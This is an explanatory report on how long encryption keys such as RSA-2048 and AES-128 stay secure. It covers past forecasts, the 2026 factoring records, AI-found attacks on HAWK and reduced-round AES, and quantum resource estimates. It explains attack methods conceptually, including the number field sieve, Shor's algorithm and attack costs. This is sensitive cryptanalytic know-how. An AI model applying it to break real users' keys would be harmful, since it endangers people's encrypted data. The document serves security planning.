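The 107 starts from the factorization of RSA-768, a 768-bit challenge number, which Thorsten Kleinjung and colleagues completed in December 2009 with about 2^67 instructions. Lenstra and Verheul's 103 counts DES key trials, which take several hundred instructions each, so the comparable figure in instructions is about 111. The difference of about four bits between 111 and 107 comes mostly from ten years of improvement in the number field sieve.

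The choice matters to an owner who sends an AES key encrypted with RSA-2048. If RSA-2048 provides 103 bits instead of 112, the first section's margin of 37 bits falls to 28.

### How the forecasts turned out

Lenstra and Verheul checked their assumption that computing power doubles every 18 months against machines for breaking DES. Starting from a 1980 design, they calculated that a $1 million machine in 1993 would need about six hours to find a key. A detailed design that Michael Wiener published that year would have needed three and a half hours. For 1998, the same rule predicted a machine 24 times as fast as the one the EFF built, an error of 4.6 bits. Lenstra and Verheul cited an explanation from Paul Kocher, who worked on the EFF machine, that the project was so small that doubling its budget would have quadrupled the speed.

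They were also wary of assuming that published machines were the best in existence. After Wiener presented his design, somebody offered him a similar machine that was already five years old for 85% of the price.

The forecast for RSA-129 was far less accurate. In August 1977 Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* introduced RSA to the public and set readers a 129-digit number to factor. Ron Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, estimated that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years. A team led by Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland factored it in 1994 with the help of about 600 volunteers, using at most 5,000 MIPS-years of computing. Even if Rivest assumed a machine that did only a million operations a second, he overestimated the work by a factor of eight trillion, or 43 bits.

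Much of the error was in the estimate from the start, although the usual explanation is that mathematicians later found better algorithms. The team did use a later algorithm, the quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance invented in 1981. But the 1978 RSA paper by Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman already contained a formula for the number of steps needed by the fastest factoring method they knew, an unpublished one by Richard Schroeppel. For a 129-digit number, at their assumed speed of a million steps a second, the formula gives about 19,000 years. Volunteers with 1,600 computers could have shared that much work even without faster machines, provided Schroeppel's method ran as well in practice as on paper.

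Rivest made his next long-range forecast in 1999, when he set a puzzle called LCS35 for the 35th anniversary of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. Solving it meant squaring a number, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed 616-digit number, and repeating this about 80 trillion times. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so buying more computers doesn't help, though factoring the 616-digit number would have given a shortcut. Rivest started from 3,000 squarings a second in 1999 and expected chips to become 13 times as fast by 2012 and another five times as fast by 2034. He therefore expected the puzzle to take 35 years, even for someone who bought the fastest new computer every year.

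Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved Rivest's puzzle in April 2019 after running an ordinary desktop computer for about three and a half years. The computer averaged about 720,000 squarings a second, nearly four times the speed Rivest had expected for 2034. A second team finished weeks later. It took about two months, using a reprogrammable chip set up for this one calculation.

Rivest had allowed for clock speeds of 10 gigahertz by 2012, but desktop processors were running at only around 4 when Fabrot finished. The squarings still went faster than Rivest had forecast because each one took far fewer clock cycles, thanks to better multiplication software and processors that do more arithmetic per cycle. The second team gained a further factor of about 20 from specialised hardware.

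The forecast for RSA-1024 was wrong in the other direction, because factoring progressed more slowly than expected. In 2010 Kleinjung and colleagues estimated that a 1,024-bit number would be about a thousand times as hard to factor as RSA-768. They thought it reasonable to expect an academic team to factor one within a decade, and advised people to stop using 1,024-bit keys within three or four years. By October 2026 nobody had publicly done so, and the largest RSA number publicly factored had fewer than 900 bits.

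Their expectation looked cautious at the time. By L(n), RSA-768 was about 6,000 times as hard to factor as the 512-bit number of 1999, and researchers had closed that gap in ten years. At Lenstra and Verheul's rates, a decade makes computing about 100 times cheaper and algorithms about 100 times better, a combined gain of 10,000-fold when only a thousandfold was needed. But algorithms had already fallen behind that rate. Extrapolating from the 1999 result gives about 2^70.6 operations for RSA-768 with the same methods. It took about 2^67, so ten years of better methods had cut the work about 12-fold, or 3.6 bits, while Lenstra and Verheul had allowed for nearly 7.

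Hardware then slowed as well. At the long-run GPU rates, computing becomes only 15 to 31 times cheaper in a decade. With another 12-fold gain from algorithms, factoring becomes 180 to 370 times cheaper, still short of a thousand. At those rates, an effort on the scale of RSA-768 would have factored RSA-1024 between about 2021 and 2024. Nobody has announced doing so, probably because algorithms improved even more slowly or because no public team wanted to pay for the computing. A government could also have done it in secret, so the lack of an announcement isn't evidence that 1,024-bit keys are safe, and the advice to abandon them was sound even though the date was wrong.

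The projection for AES-128 therefore depends mostly on the predictable part of the model. Different assumptions about hardware and budgets changed the 2026 result by only a few bits, and the shortest AES key is 38 bits longer than even the model's own figure. It remains uncertain whether someone will find a much faster attack on AES. For RSA, nearly half of the projected yearly loss is an allowance for future ideas. That allowance was about three bits too large over the decade to 2009, but a decade of slow progress doesn't rule out a sudden large advance. Lenstra and Verheul pointed to the knapsack systems, a popular family of public-key methods in the 1980s that a new type of attack suddenly broke. At least one of the two considered it irresponsible to rely on any current cryptosystem for long without strong physical protection of all the keys, including the public ones.

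## How much do better algorithms and software, including those found by AI, lower the cost of attack?

Lenstra and Verheul assumed that better algorithms would reduce the security of an RSA key by two-thirds of a bit a year and would not weaken symmetric keys. Several results from 2026 are relevant to those assumptions. In September, engineers twice broke the record for factoring an RSA number, both times with help from AI. In July, the AI developer Anthropic published attacks on a proposed signature scheme and a weakened version of AES. Its own model found each attack for about $100,000.

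### How the number field sieve works

To factor n, the number field sieve searches for two numbers, x and y, whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by n. So n divides x² − y², which equals (x − y)(x + y). At least half the time, one of n's two prime factors divides x − y and the other divides x + y. The greatest common divisor of x − y and n is then one of those primes, and a computer can find it almost instantly, even for numbers with hundreds of digits.

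For n = 1,817, the square of 43 is 1,849, which leaves a remainder of 32, or 2^5, when divided by n. The square of 47 is 2,209, which leaves 392, or 2^3 × 7^2. Neither remainder is a square, but their product, 12,544, is the square of 112. The product of 43 and 47 is 2,021, which leaves a remainder of 204, so 204² and 112² leave the same remainder. The difference between 204 and 112 is 92, which shares the factor 23 with n, and 1,817 is 23 × 79.

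The example works because 32 and 392 have only small prime factors. Remainders like these are called relations, and they are very rare for a large n. The number field sieve makes them more common by replacing each large remainder with two smaller numbers. The programmer chooses a polynomial f and a number m such that n divides f(m). The program then tries pairs of whole numbers, a and b. Each pair produces two numbers, one from a − bm and one from f, and counts as a relation if both have only small prime factors. The exposition *The Number Field Sieve* describes a simple way to get a polynomial, which is to write n in base m and use the digits as coefficients. This always works, but other polynomials usually produce more relations, so people attempting record factorizations spend a lot of computing time looking for a good one.

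Collecting relations is most of the work, and it is easy to split across machines because each can search its own range of pairs without communicating with the others.

Next, the program builds a matrix with a row for each relation and a column for each prime. Each entry shows whether the prime appears an odd or an even number of times. The program looks for a set of rows in which every column adds up to an even number, because the product of those relations is a square. In the example, 2 appears five times in one remainder and three times in the other, so it appears eight times in their product.

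Finally, the program takes the square root of that product to get x and y, and computes the common factor. If the factor is 1 or n, the program tries another set of rows.

For a number k bits long, the running-time formula from the previous section becomes

L = exp(1.923 × (0.693k)^(1/3) × (ln(0.693k))^(2/3))

The table shows how many bits of work each doubling of k adds, alongside the number it would add if the cost grew as a power of k or as 2^k.

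| Length of the number (bits) | Cost grows as k^10 | Number field sieve | Cost grows as 2^k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 to 1,024 | +10 | +23 | +512 |
| 1,024 to 2,048 | +10 | +30 | +1,024 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | +10 | +40 | +2,048 |

The work needed to factor a k-bit number with the number field sieve eventually outgrows any fixed power of k, but it grows much more slowly than 2^k. Each doubling of k multiplies a fixed power of k by the same factor, while it multiplies the sieve's work by a larger factor each time. But the exponent in the sieve's work depends mostly on the cube root of k, so doubling k raises that exponent by only about 35%, whereas the exponent of 2^k doubles. Mathematicians call this growth subexponential, and it explains why RSA keys have to be much longer than AES keys for the same security.

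### The factoring records of September 2026

On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored RSA-260, a 260-digit (862-bit) challenge number. The previous record was the 829-bit RSA-250, factored in February 2020 (Gudipati 2026, *50286...78379 (130-digits)*).

Factoring RSA-250 took about 2,700 core-years, where a core-year is the work one processor core does in a year. Schneier (2020), in *RSA-250 Factored*, divides this into 2,450 core-years for sieving and 250 for the matrix. The team used tens of thousands of machines over a few months. In *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020), Nadia Heninger, a member of the team, says that regularly setting new records is necessary for updating recommendations on key length.

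Lu published a technical account six days after his result. Root.cz, in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, reports that he spent 643 GPU-days choosing a polynomial, 3,813 on sieving and 467 on the matrix, about 4,900 GPU-days (13.5 GPU-years) in total. The main computation lasted about two weeks and produced 13.85 billion relations, of which 8.3 billion were distinct, and a matrix with 656 million rows. Lu estimated the cost at about $414,000 at market prices for GPU time, but he ran the job on otherwise idle capacity.

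A researcher at INRIA, the French institute that developed the software for RSA-250, estimated that RSA-260 was about three times as hard to factor as RSA-250, according to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*. The formula gives 2.6 times. By the researcher's estimate, the 2020 methods would have needed about 8,100 core-years to factor RSA-260, so each GPU-year replaced 600 core-years.

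Most of that 600-fold difference exists because a GPU is much bigger and more expensive than a single core. Lu's figures imply a price of about $3.50 per GPU-hour, while the machines that Curi Martínez and Ramele rented to search for DES keys cost about 4 cents an hour per processor. At that price, 8,100 core-years would cost about $3 million, or $6 million if two rented processors share one physical core, as they often do. Lu's method therefore cost only about 7 to 15 times less. This fits his estimate that he had cut the cost of sieving about tenfold compared with the best previous public methods.

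A tenfold saving is 3.3 bits, or half a bit a year over the six and a half years since RSA-250. That is slightly less than the two-thirds of a bit a year that Lenstra and Verheul assumed in 2001. Some of the saving also came from moving the work to GPUs, which can only happen once. So AI-assisted programming has not yet pushed factoring ahead of their trend.

Lu used an existing algorithm, the number field sieve. He started from CADO-NFS, INRIA's open-source program, and moved the heaviest computations to GPUs. Cognition's coding agents, called Devin, helped write and speed up the GPU code, tune the parameters and organise the runs. Programmers had already run one step of the sieving on GPUs more than a decade earlier. The agents therefore probably contributed mainly expert labour, which had been scarce because few people know both the number field sieve and GPU programming well.

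The choice of algorithm still matters more than the machine. Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs*, a program that runs the older quadratic sieve entirely on GPUs, factored the 512-bit number of 1999 in about 700 GPU-hours in July 2026. Scaling down Lu's figures with the formula suggests that the number field sieve would need one or two GPU-hours for the same number. The formula is unreliable over such a long range, but a several-hundredfold gap equals about 9 bits, or 18 years of cheaper hardware at half a bit a year.

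Lu's record lasted less than a month. Later in September, Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, factored the 896-bit number RSA-896 with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and up to 2,048 high-end GPUs, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People* (2026). By the formula, RSA-896 is 2.6 times as hard to factor as RSA-260. At Lu's efficiency, factoring it would take about 12,800 GPU-days, or six days on 2,048 GPUs, and cost about $1.1 million.

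### How far away is RSA-2048?

By the formula, RSA-2048 is about 90 billion (2^36.4) times as hard to factor as RSA-260. NIST's version of the formula gives nearly the same gap. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, rates an 862-bit key at 74 bits of security, and the NIST formula in the previous section gave 110 bits for RSA-2048.

The table extends Lu's costs to longer keys. The last two columns show how long it would be before each job cost as little as factoring RSA-260 did in 2026. The rate of half a bit a year assumes only that hardware gets cheaper, while one bit a year assumes that software and algorithms also keep improving about as fast as they have since 2020.

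| Key | Difficulty relative to RSA-260 | GPU-years | Cost in 2026 | Years at 0.5 bits a year | Years at 1 bit a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-896 | 2.6 | 35 | $1.1 million | 3 | 1 |
| RSA-1024 | 78 | 1,050 | $32 million | 13 | 6 |
| RSA-2048 | 90 billion | 1.2 trillion | $37 quadrillion | 73 | 36 |

A large company or a government could already afford to factor RSA-1024, which would take a cluster of 2,048 GPUs about six months. LORIA's *Integer Factoring Records* includes a number of about this size, the 320-digit 2^1061 − 1, which volunteers factored in 2012. But they used a variant of the sieve that works only on numbers with a special form, and RSA keys don't have that form.

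How soon an attacker could break RSA-2048 depends heavily on their budget. An attacker willing to spend $41 billion has 100,000 times Lu's budget, equivalent to 16.6 bits. Even that attacker would have to wait about 40 years if attacks get cheaper by half a bit a year, or 20 years at one bit a year. So an owner who sends a model's encryption key under RSA-2048 can expect it to stay safe from ordinary computers for a couple of decades, provided that nobody finds a substantially better algorithm.

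These projections assume that the attacker has enough memory. In the standard analysis of the sieve, the number of rows in the matrix grows as the square root of the total work. RSA-2048 would therefore need about 300,000 times as many rows as RSA-260, or 200 trillion. RSA-260's matrix had about 150 non-zero entries per row and would fit in roughly 400 gigabytes. At the same density, the matrix for RSA-2048 would take up about 180 petabytes, enough to fill the memory of two million 80-gigabyte GPUs.

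To solve the matrix, the program multiplies it by a vector over and over, and the machines also have to exchange results after each multiplication. Sieving doesn't require this exchange, so adding machines speeds up sieving much more easily than the matrix step. An attacker could collect extra relations to make the matrix smaller, but this would require more sieving. Extrapolating from GPU-years therefore probably underestimates how hard it would be to factor RSA-2048 with today's algorithm.

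### An attack on RSA that avoids factoring

An attacker can also defeat RSA without factoring the number. In September 2026, researchers at UC San Diego and Inria in Nancy published an attack on "textbook" RSA, which applies the private key to a number without first adding padding (a fixed format, often with random data). The attacker sends billions of chosen numbers to a device that holds the key and collects the answers. With enough computation, the attacker can work out what the device would answer for a new number without learning the key.

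Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* reports that a new attack reduces the number of operations needed to crack textbook RSA from 2^80 to 2^65 for a 1,024-bit key and from 2^112 to 2^90 for a 2,048-bit key. If those estimates survive peer review, textbook RSA with a 2,048-bit key has 22 fewer bits of security than the key's length suggests.

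The researchers carried out the 1,024-bit attack in 1,380 core-years over five months. Factoring a 1,024-bit number with the RSA-250 software would take about 540,000 core-years by the formula. The saving is about 390-fold, or 8.6 bits, while the published security levels suggest 15 bits, so those levels are only rough estimates.

The security writer Bruce Schneier was less impressed, pointing out in Schneier (2026), *Entries Tagged "RSA"*, that the idea dates from 2007, that the attack forges signatures without recovering the private key, and that most uses of RSA include padding. Tom's Hardware reports that attackers could also decrypt captured traffic. Both accounts can be right because textbook RSA uses the same calculation to sign and to decrypt. Some hardware modules for storing keys allow this calculation without padding. A model's owner would be at risk if an attacker had access to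 such a module for a while, lost that access, and later obtained an encrypted data key. A service that limits the number of requests would prevent the attack.

### Claude's attack on HAWK

A digital signature lets anyone with the public key check that a message came from the holder of the matching private key. HAWK is a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Its designers submitted it to NIST for standardization, and it passed two rounds of expert review over two years. *notes on the anthropic cryptographic blogpost* describes it as one of nine remaining candidates and the only one based on lattices.

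A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. HAWK's security depends on how hard it is to find the transformation that turns one lattice into another. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry, called a nontrivial automorphism, could exploit it. They had not settled whether HAWK's lattice had one that an attacker could find.

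Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview took about 60 hours to find a symmetry in the lattice used by HAWK, a signature scheme. The symmetry speeds up a search through the lattice's points. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, it reduces the expected number of operations needed to recover the private key from 2^64 to 2^38. At a billion operations a second, the attack would take less than five minutes instead of 585 years. It still takes exponential time, and larger HAWK keys are still impractical to break. But HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its original security, and short keys were much of its appeal.

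Several copies of the model worked on the problem together, with access to published papers and mathematical software. One copy rejected the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. Their advice was mostly about keeping track of ideas and choosing software libraries.

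Anthropic sells access to Claude, so it benefits from impressive results, but there is good independent evidence for this one. The company released demonstration code that runs the attack, and it had shown the attack to HAWK's designers in June. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that the designers withdrew the scheme.

Nobody had deployed HAWK. Breaking a signature scheme would not by itself decrypt a stolen file, but it could expose model weights indirectly. An attacker who could forge the signed proof that an enclave sends to the key management service could request the data key.

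### Claude's attack on seven rounds of AES

AES-128 scrambles each block of data in ten rounds of the same operations. Cryptographers study versions with fewer rounds to see how close the best attacks come to the full cipher. Claude improved the best attack on the seven-round version.

In this meet-in-the-middle attack, the attacker computes a large table of intermediate results in advance and later looks up values in it, which saves time but requires more storage. The previous best version had to try 256 possible values at one stage and look up each one. Claude found a fingerprint for the table entries that is the same whichever of the 256 values is correct, so the attacker no longer has to guess. Claude named the method the Möbius Bridge. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but with some further improvements the attack is 200 to 800 times as fast as before, a gain of 7.6 to 9.6 bits,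 depending on how one counts the running time.

Even with this gain, nobody could carry out the attack on seven rounds. The earlier work it builds on assumes that the attacker can have 2^105 blocks of their choice encrypted under the secret key. An encrypted two-terabyte file of model weights contains about 2^37 blocks, and the thief didn't choose any of them. The attack also doesn't work on all ten rounds of AES-128, so the full cipher is as strong as it was before.

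People contributed few ideas but had to push the model. In early runs, Claude wrote that there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied block cipher. A researcher told it to look for genuinely new ideas and suggested the seven-round version. Over the next three days he sent only three substantive messages, all telling it not to settle for easier problems. The key idea came three days later, and Claude refined it over a few more days. By then it had written about a billion tokens (word fragments).

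Checking the AES attack took longer than finding it. Two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct, and the company says its staff spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to check it. They also consulted academics. Nobody can run the attack, so checking it means checking the argument in the paper. The HAWK attack was much easier to check because anyone can run it on a random key and see whether it recovers the key.

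Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, judged the two results to be "overall just very different in quality" in Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, he also argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at finding attacks, because standards bodies are comparing many new schemes before people depend on them. He made an exception for the case where AI undermines every hard problem cryptographers rely on.

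### Can computing power buy new attacks?

Anthropic then tried Claude on other ciphers. The table compares these results with the first two. The company is still checking the later results and hasn't published full details of them.

| Target | Best earlier attack | Claude's attack |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2^64 operations | 2^38 operations |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | Needs 2^105 chosen blocks | 200 to 800 times as fast |
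| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | 2^86 operations, 2^98 pairs of blocks | Under an hour on a desktop, fewer than 2^30 blocks |
| Serpent-128, 6 of 32 rounds | 2^90 decryptions, over 2^70 pairs of blocks | Practical to run |
| Salsa20, Poseidon and SHA-1 | Not stated | Less than 10 times as fast |

An eight-core desktop computer runs about 2^46 clock cycles in an hour, so the attack on 13 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, saves at least 40 bits. The researchers can run the attack to confirm that it works. Independent academics helped build a set of test problems called CryptanalysisBench. *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) reports that models working on these problems found flaws that the benchmark's creators believe were new, including one that lets an attacker recover the key of a cipher called SpoC and an error in the security proof of an encryption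 scheme called KINDI. Schneier considered the results early but worth watching.

Money can therefore buy new attack ideas, at least against some targets. An attacker relying on hardware alone would need 67 million times as much of it to gain 26 bits against HAWK-256. Anthropic spent $100,000 on the model that found the attack. Another $100,000 might not buy another 26 bits, because the post reports successes but not how many searches failed, and the gains on Salsa20, Poseidon and SHA-1 were small. Sudden breaks can also happen without AI. Anthropic mentions SIKE, an earlier candidate for NIST's post-quantum standards, which could be broken in an hour on a laptop.

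Established ciphers have so far held up much better than new ones. Claude improved an impractical attack on a reduced version of AES, the most thoroughly studied cipher. Anthropic expects more weaknesses in ciphers that have had too little scrutiny. An owner of model weights can avoid much of that risk by encrypting the file with AES, but still depends on newer schemes if post-quantum methods protect the key in transit.

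In November 2026, rumours spread that an AI company had found a fast way to factor large numbers or had broken RSA-2048. The paper Anthropic published on 30 November did not concern RSA. It described theoretical attacks on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two post-quantum standards based on lattices, that would need an impossibly large quantum computer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026). Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who read the paper in advance, thought the result appeared to come entirely from prompting Claude, as CoinGape reports in *Anthropic's Claude-Found Cryptography Breakthrough Won't Affect RSA, Says Nadim Kobeissi*. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that US agencies and eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, still urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography.

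*OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) reports that Google Research also published factoring results that month, but the algorithms were still subexponential and didn't break RSA. The article adds that even a polynomial-time algorithm might be too slow for real keys, depending on how much computation it needs.

A new attack on a cipher is better described by its chance of appearing each year and the number of bits it would remove than by a steady loss of bits per year. A steady rate worked tolerably for factoring, where many small improvements added up to a trend. Suppose, for illustration, that each year brings a 1% chance of an attack that removes 26 bits from AES-128's security. The average loss is only about a quarter of a bit a year, but the chance of such an attack within 30 years is 26%. It would cut the key's margin against a search network as fast as Bitcoin's from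 33 bits to 7, and cheaper hardware would use up the rest in about 14 years at half a bit a year. If the yearly chance were 5%, the 30-year chance would be 79%. Nobody has measured the true probability, but if each search for ideas costs $100,000 and the price keeps falling, more people will search.

The difficulty of checking AI-found attacks gives defenders little protection. It delays the publication of attacks that nobody can run, but a thief with an encrypted file needs an attack that works and can test one by trying it on the file. Thieves and governments also have no reason to publish a successful attack, so the public record may lag behind what the best-equipped attackers can do.

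Designers can use the same models to find weaknesses before they deploy a scheme, as Green hopes. Since later fixes don't protect files that have already been stolen, owners have to allow for new attacks when they encrypt. If an attack halved the strength of AES in bits, as Claude's roughly did to HAWK, AES-256 would still provide 128 bits, but AES-128 would provide only 64, and 22 gaming cards could try every key in a year.

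## How would a quantum computer change the timetable?

The projections so far assume that attackers use ordinary computers. A quantum computer works with qubits, which can hold a weighted combination of 0 and 1. It could run two algorithms for attacking cryptographic keys. Shor's algorithm (1994) would break RSA and elliptic-curve keys of any practical length. Grover's algorithm (1996) would speed up the search for an AES key, but not enough to make the search practical. No existing machine can run either against a real key, so the timetable depends on how large a machine an attack needs and when somebody builds it.

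### Shor's algorithm against RSA and elliptic curves

Like the number field sieve, Shor's algorithm looks for two numbers whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by n, but one of them is always 1. For n = 1,817, the example used earlier, the algorithm uses the remainders of 3, 3², 3³ and so on. These reach 1 at the 858th power and then repeat, so their period is 858. Halfway through, 3^429 leaves a remainder of 1,105, whose square leaves a remainder of 1. So n divides 1,105² − 1 = 1,104 × 1,106. The first number shares the factor 23 with n, and the second shares 79. If the period is odd, or the halfway remainder is n − 1, the attacker tries another number in place of 3.

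An ordinary computer can do all of this quickly except find the period, which for an RSA-2048 key is usually hundreds of digits long. A quantum computer can prepare a combination of a vast number of exponents and compute all their remainders in one pass. Reading the result immediately would give only one random exponent and its remainder, so the algorithm first applies a Fourier transform, which detects the frequency of a repeating pattern. This cancels out most of the possible readings, and an ordinary computer can work out the period from one of those that remain.

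An elliptic-curve private key is the number of steps between two published points on a curve. Shor's algorithm finds this number by a similar search for a period.

Longer RSA keys add little protection against a quantum computer. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimates that factoring an n-bit number takes about 0.3n³ Toffoli gates, the logic steps that use most of the computer's resources. Doubling the key length therefore multiplies the work by eight, which adds 3 bits of security, whereas going from 2,048 to 4,096 bits adds 40 bits against the number field sieve on an ordinary computer. A more recent design, in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* (Gidney, 2025), needs 6.5 billion gates (about 2^33) for RSA-2048 and 270 billion for RSA-8192. Each gate takes far longer than a step on an ordinary computer, but an attacker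 who can run enough of them to break RSA-2048 can probably soon break RSA-8192.

Elliptic-curve keys are even more vulnerable than RSA keys because they are shorter, and the resources Shor's algorithm needs depend mostly on key size. Aaronson, in *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, expects quantum computers to break them a bit before RSA.

### Grover's algorithm against AES

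AES has no known period of this kind. Grover's algorithm can search N keys in about (π/4)√N steps, which halves the security level in bits, so breaking AES-128 would take about 2^64 trial encryptions instead of 2^128. Christof Zalka proved that no quantum search can do better if it treats the cipher as a black box.

Each step starts from the result of the one before, so extra machines help much less than in an ordinary search. If k machines divide the keys among themselves, each still takes √(N/k) steps. A hundred machines finish only ten times sooner and do ten times as much work in total.

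Suppose a quantum computer could test an AES key in one microsecond. This assumption favors the attacker, because fast designs need about that long for a single round of error correction. One machine would then take about 460,000 years to find an AES-128 key. To finish in ten years, an attacker would need 2.1 billion machines, which would do about 2^79 trial encryptions between them. For AES-256, the attacker would need 7 × 10^47 machines. Even at 200 atoms each, those machines would contain more atoms than the Earth.

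*An Economic Model for Quantum Key-Recovery Attacks against Ideal Ciphers* estimates that, under its most optimistic forecast of quantum technology, finding an AES-128 key would cost at least $98 billion if the attacker can wait 100 years and $980 billion if they want it within ten. In the paper's formula, a machine ten times as fast makes the attack 100 times cheaper. The paper suggests 60 billion gates a second as a safe upper limit on speed. Gidney's machine would manage about 40,000 Toffoli gates a second, and at that speed the search would cost far more.

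AES-128 is therefore safe from this attack in practice. Zalka's proof doesn't rule out a quantum attack that exploits the cipher's structure, but AES-256 adds a margin of safety against one and needs little extra computation.

### How many qubits would it take to factor RSA-2048?

Good physical qubits, the hardware elements of a quantum computer, make an error about once in a thousand operations, and factoring RSA-2048 takes billions of operations. An error-correcting code therefore spreads each logical qubit over many physical ones and checks them repeatedly, so that the machine can fix errors before they build up. Error correction accounts for most of the hardware in every estimate.

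In 2019 Gidney and Ekerå estimated that 20 million qubits could factor RSA-2048 in eight hours. They assumed a flat grid of superconducting qubits, each connected only to its neighbours, with an error rate of 0.1% and one round of error checks every microsecond. Under the same assumptions, Gidney estimated in 2025 that 897,864 qubits could do it in five days, which he rounds up to a million qubits and a week.

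Gidney's design uses at most 1,409 logical qubits, fewer than the 2,048 bits of the number it factors, because it computes only an approximate result from many small remainders. It also uses a denser code to store the 1,280 logical qubits that are idle most of the time, which reduces the physical qubits needed for each from 1,352 to 430. The algorithm has to run about nine times, and each run takes 12 hours.

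In February 2026 a Sydney company, Iceberg Quantum, lowered the estimate to fewer than 100,000 physical qubits, with a runtime of about a month. Its paper, *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026), uses low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, which pack many logical qubits into one block but need connections between qubits that are not neighbours. Aaronson found the estimate plausible, though he had not checked the details. His main worry was that such connections are hard to build, especially between superconducting qubits.

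Lasers can hold single atoms and move them next to one another, which makes it easier to connect distant ones. In March 2026, Cain, Xu and colleagues proposed several machines of this type in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*. Their best-known result is that 26,000 atoms could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in ten days. Factoring RSA-2048 would take 102,000 atoms and 97 days. A machine with about 13,000 atoms could also factor it, but would take roughly 27 years by the paper's figures for the time per gate.

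The French company Alice & Bob published the latest of these estimates on 29 October 2026. In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, Pappalardo (2026) calculates that 22,593 cat qubits could factor RSA-2048 in 3.14 days. A cat qubit stores its value in light trapped in a superconducting circuit. The design makes bit flips, where 0 turns into 1 or 1 into 0, extremely rare, so the error-correcting code only has to correct the other kind of error, phase flips.

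The headline number is for a machine with no bit flips. According to ScienceAlert, this means avoiding them for 100 years, while the company's best qubit so far averages 44 minutes without one. With a bit flip about once an hour, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits. The paper has not yet been peer reviewed.

The last column of the table multiplies the number of qubits by the runtime.

| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Machine | Physical qubits | Runtime | Assumed error rate | Time per round of checks | Qubit-days |
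|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | Superconducting grid | 20 million | 8 hours | 0.1% | 1 microsecond | 6.7 million |
| Gidney, 2025 | Superconducting grid | 897,864 | 5 days | 0.1% | 1 microsecond | 4.5 million |
| Webster and colleagues, 2026 | Fast qubits, longer connections | Under 100,000 | 1 month | 0.1% | 1 microsecond | 3 million |
| Webster and colleagues, 2026 | Slow qubits, longer connections | 9.5 million | 1 month | 0.1% | 1 millisecond | 290 million |
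| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | Neutral atoms | 102,000 | 97 days | 0.1% | 1 millisecond | 9.9 million |
| Pappalardo, 2026 | Cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 0.05% phase flips, no bit flips | 1 microsecond | 71,000 |

### Why the estimates do not form one trend

Only the first two rows describe the same kind of machine, so the fall from 20 million qubits in 2019 to 22,593 in 2026 is not a single trend that can be extrapolated. Between the first two rows, the number of qubits fell 22-fold but qubit-days fell by only a third, because Gidney accepted a much longer runtime in exchange for a smaller machine. That is still progress for an attacker, since nobody has been able to build even the smaller machine.

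In the two rows from Webster and colleagues, the same approach needs about a hundred times as many qubits to finish in a month when the qubits are a thousand times slower. Designers can also use fewer qubits of the same kind if they accept a longer runtime. About 611,000 of Pappalardo's cat qubits could finish in 1.25 hours, and Clubic's *Le chiffrement qui protège les banques en ligne pourrait céder* gives a slower version that uses 21,188 qubits and takes just over eight days.

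A 2021 design already called for only 13,000 qubits, with a runtime of 177 days, according to *Estimating the Energy Requirements to Operate a Cryptanalytically Relevant Quantum Computer*, a review for the research organisation RAND (Parker and Vermeer, 2023). The design also needed a separate quantum memory with 430 million storage slots, which nobody knows how to build.

The longer record does show a large improvement. Parker and Vermeer's table starts in 2009 with an estimate of 6.5 billion qubits running for 410 days. Qubit-days fell about 400,000-fold, or nearly 19 bits, in the ten years to Gidney and Ekerå's estimate, almost entirely because of better algorithms and system design. That decline is several times faster than the half bit a year from cheaper ordinary hardware, but it did not make RSA any easier to break in those years because nobody had a machine that could run the attack.

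### When could somebody build one?

Existing machines are far smaller. Cain and colleagues cite an experiment that ran error-corrected operations on up to 500 physical qubits, and another that trapped 6,100 atoms but did not compute with them. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* puts machines with suitable error rates at 100 to 1,000 qubits. Shor's algorithm is still difficult to run on today's hardware, even for small numbers. Bagourd (2025), in *Practical Challenges in Executing Shor's Algorithm on Existing Quantum Platforms*, found that programmers have to tailor the circuit to each number and that error rates are high and unstable.

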